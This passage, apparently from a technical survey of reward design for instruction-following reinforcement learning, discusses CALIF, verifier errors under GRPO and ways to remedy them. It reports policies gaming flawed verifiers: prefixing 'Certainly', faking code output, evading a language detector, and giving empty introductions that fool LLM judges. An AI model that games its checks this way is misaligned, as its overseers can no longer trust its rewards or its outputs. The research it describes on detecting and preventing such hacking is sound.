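log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | x, y) + log p(y | x) + a constant

The first term on the right is high when the response satisfies the constraints, which a program can check. The second is high when the response is a likely answer to the request alone. IF-RLVR leaves out the second term.

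CALIF puts a limited version of it back. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without. A frozen copy of the model then calculates the average log-probability per token of each answer, given only the request. Call the result ℓ₀ for the answer written with constraints and ℓ₁ for the other. During training, the same calculation gives ℓ for each new response. If V is the share of constraints that the response satisfies, and ℓ₀ is below ℓ₁ as usual, the reward is:

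reward = V, if ℓ is below ℓ₀

reward = V + 0.1, if ℓ is between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ and V is above 0

reward = 0, if ℓ is above ℓ₁

Take the penicillin request, with its limits of 60 words and three bullets, and suppose that ℓ₀ is −1.5 and ℓ₁ is −0.9. The values of ℓ are invented:

| Response | ℓ | V | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three bullets that each contain only a comma | −5.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Response B, with the correct name, date and place | −1.2 | 1 | 1.1 |
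| Three bullets that repeat the same short sentence | −0.4 | 1 | 0 |

GRPO rescales the rewards for each prompt, so even the bonus of 0.1 can have a large effect. If every response to a prompt passes the check and half of them earn the bonus, those with the bonus get an advantage of 1 and the rest get −1. This may be why bonuses from 0.001 to 1.0 all preserved quality in the study's tests.

The upper limit is there because repetition makes text very predictable. The researchers tested this with Qwen3-1.7B:

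| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraints only (IF-RLVR) | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Constraints plus a bonus that rises with likelihood | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

With the unlimited bonus, the policy wrote long, repetitive answers that were even worse than those from IF-RLVR. Removing only CALIF's lower limit gave almost the same result as IF-RLVR. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model also preserved quality, but constraint satisfaction rose by less than one point.

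CALIF's main drawback is that it achieves only about 43% of IF-RLVR's average gain in constraint satisfaction. But it seems to help more broadly. On three benchmarks that score responses with checklists, models trained with CALIF beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while models trained with IF-RLVR beat them in 14.

The study also replaced the likelihood bonus with a bonus for responses that a language-model judge rated above average. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, quality was slightly higher than with CALIF (5.43 against 5.23 for the Tulu model), but constraint satisfaction was about three points lower. The judge used the same rating prompt as the final evaluation, which probably raised its quality score. CALIF needs no second model, but it depends on the starting model giving good answers.

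### Rising reward without better answers

A rising reward during training isn't reliable evidence of a better policy. In the VerIF experiments by Peng and colleagues, the reward rose fastest when a language model checked every constraint, but adding code checks produced a slightly better policy.

Rewards from different verifiers are also hard to compare, because one verifier may be more lenient than another. An untrained 7-billion-parameter verifier gave higher rewards at the start of training than IF-Verifier-7B, the version trained for verification, but produced a worse policy. Developers therefore need a separate test that isn't part of the training reward.

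Checklists can omit a requirement as basic as answering the request. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* includes its general criterion because early policies wrote overviews instead of answers. For the penicillin request, such an overview might promise three bullets naming the discoverer and giving the date, and a lenient judge could credit it with meeting several requirements.

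The general criterion has the maximum weight of 100, but if four other items also have that weight, a response that fails it loses only a fifth of the score. The criterion therefore reduces the reward for overviews without ruling them out.

### Why wrongly accepted responses can do more harm

Suppose a policy writes 20 responses to the penicillin request. Six are correct, twelve contain a mistake, and two are introductions with no answer. One verifier is too strict and rejects correct responses that use hyphens as bullets. Another is too lenient and accepts the two introductions.

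| Response | Number | Correct reward | Strict verifier | Lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with round bullets | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, with hyphens | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Genuine attempt with a mistake | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Introduction with no answer | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The lenient verifier is more accurate, with 18 correct verdicts to the strict verifier's 17, but the strict verifier rewards only correct responses. Training with the strict verifier is slower because half of the good examples get no reward. The policy can still learn to answer correctly with round bullets.

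The lenient verifier always gives an empty introduction a reward of 1, but it gives a genuine attempt 1 only a third of the time. Training therefore makes empty introductions more common. If they grew to half of all responses and genuine attempts stayed as accurate as before, the same verifier would accept 60% of bad responses instead of 14%. The policy might still learn to answer correctly, since correct attempts also earn 1. But once every response earns 1, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from, so any remaining empty introductions can persist.

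Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse the simpler case of random errors. They define:

J = share of good responses accepted − share of bad responses accepted

In their model of GRPO, accuracy rises if J is positive, stays the same if J is zero, and falls if J is negative. Random errors that leave J above zero slow learning but don't change the final accuracy. In the example, J is 0.50 for the strict verifier and 0.86 for the lenient one, so the lenient one should be better by this formula. That is wrong here because the errors aren't random, and the policy can learn to exploit them by writing an introduction and stopping.

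Wrong acceptances also seem to do more harm than wrong rejections when errors are random. In a coding experiment by Rad and colleagues, two runs had the same J of 0.3. The policy finished at 16.0% when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6% when most were wrong acceptances, a small difference. Without errors, it finished at 20.8%.

### Experiments with planted errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted systematic errors in an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained two small models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, to add and subtract decimal numbers. Some versions of the verifier accepted any response that contained a particular word.

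When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it and then solve the problem as usual. Soon almost every response earned the full reward, so learning stopped at 64.3% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with the perfect verifier. When the word was "python", the policy wrote text that looked like code and made up its output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. The outcome depended on how common the rewarded behaviour was at the start and whether it usually appeared with correct answers.

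A verifier's initial error rate poorly predicted how well the policy trained against it would do. One verifier accepted answers that were somewhat too high or too low, and learning levelled off early. Another accepted errors in only one direction, so it made fewer mistakes at first, but its policy did worse. Egashira and colleagues suggest that this second verifier consistently pushed the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

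Wrong rejections mostly delayed gains in accuracy. One extreme verifier rejected every answer in English, which at first included nearly all the correct ones. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated words that confused the language detector. Both then got better at arithmetic, though a user who wanted an answer in English would still have been badly served. If a verifier rejects every response to some type of request, the policy learns nothing about that type.

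Training does not always make a verifier's wrong acceptances more common. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied naturally occurring gaps in the tests that check computer programs. The gaps inflated the training reward, but the share of wrongly rewarded programs stayed flat and the policies still improved. Each gap belonged to one task, so the policy may have had no general trick to learn. A judge that accepts the same empty phrase for thousands of prompts is more dangerous because the policy can learn one trick that works on all of them.

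### Language models that accept empty answers

Some language-model judges make this mistake. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered it when a training run collapsed. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only stock phrases that might introduce a solution. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, accepted them even though it had been given the correct answer.

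The team then tested a range of judges on responses with no content. Some open models accepted these responses more than half the time. The strongest commercial models then available accepted them much less often, but each still accepted some. Larger judges weren't reliably better at rejecting them, and asking a judge to reason first or taking a majority vote didn't reliably help.

The problem also appears in later work. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments from *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2026) in which five of ten mathematics training runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses. The runs differed only in their random seed, so a single successful run is weak evidence that a verifier is safe.

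Checklist judges can make subtler errors. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tracked medical criteria that a policy appeared to start meeting during training. With a weak judge, the share of these criteria credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%. Gupta and Joshi report no such trend with a strong judge. Even so, judges without the checklist preferred the original model's answers on 78% of prompts. A better judge can correct wrong verdicts but can't add criteria missing from the checklist.

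### Retraining the verifier

Examples of empty responses can teach a judge to reject them. Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 model-written solutions down to their first sentence, labelled them as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The retrained judges accepted almost none of the empty responses in the test, including kinds absent from the training data, and still agreed closely with people on normal answers. But the team tested the judges only on a fixed set of responses.

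*AdvJudge-Zero* tested a similar remedy during reinforcement learning. Retraining the judge prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets. A new search still found short phrases that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time, so developers may need to keep retraining the judge as the policy finds new mistakes in it.

Repeated training is even more important when the policy acts as its own verifier, as in *Soft-SVeRL*, because the policy can raise its reward by judging more leniently. With labelled examples and a penalty for approving failed responses, the policy's IFEval score reached 75.6%, up from 73.9% before training. A run with examples from the policy's current responses reached 76.3%, and increasing the number of verdicts per item from three to eight gave 77.0%.

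### Mixing code, judges and trusted checks

Code and language-model verifiers fail in different ways, so using both can limit the effect of either's mistakes. A language model might accept a response that contains only an empty introduction, but a program that checks for three bullets would reject it. VerIF and checklist feedback both average the two kinds of score, so an exploit that works on only one verifier earns partial credit. Requiring a response to pass both would let through fewer bad responses but reject more good ones.

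Other systems let a language model overrule code. *TinyV*, a method for mathematics, uses a small model to check an answer only after a program has rejected it. This recovers correct answers in unusual formats and raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points. But the small model can also accept wrong answers that the program correctly rejected, and Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's developers did not report how often that happens.

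A more expensive verifier can help even if developers use it only occasionally. When Egashira and colleagues used the perfect verifier on one training step in ten, policies that had previously levelled off continued to improve. The "python" policy still collapsed unless they used the perfect verifier on every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the text that the flawed verifier wrongly accepted, but it also learned to include a correct solution.
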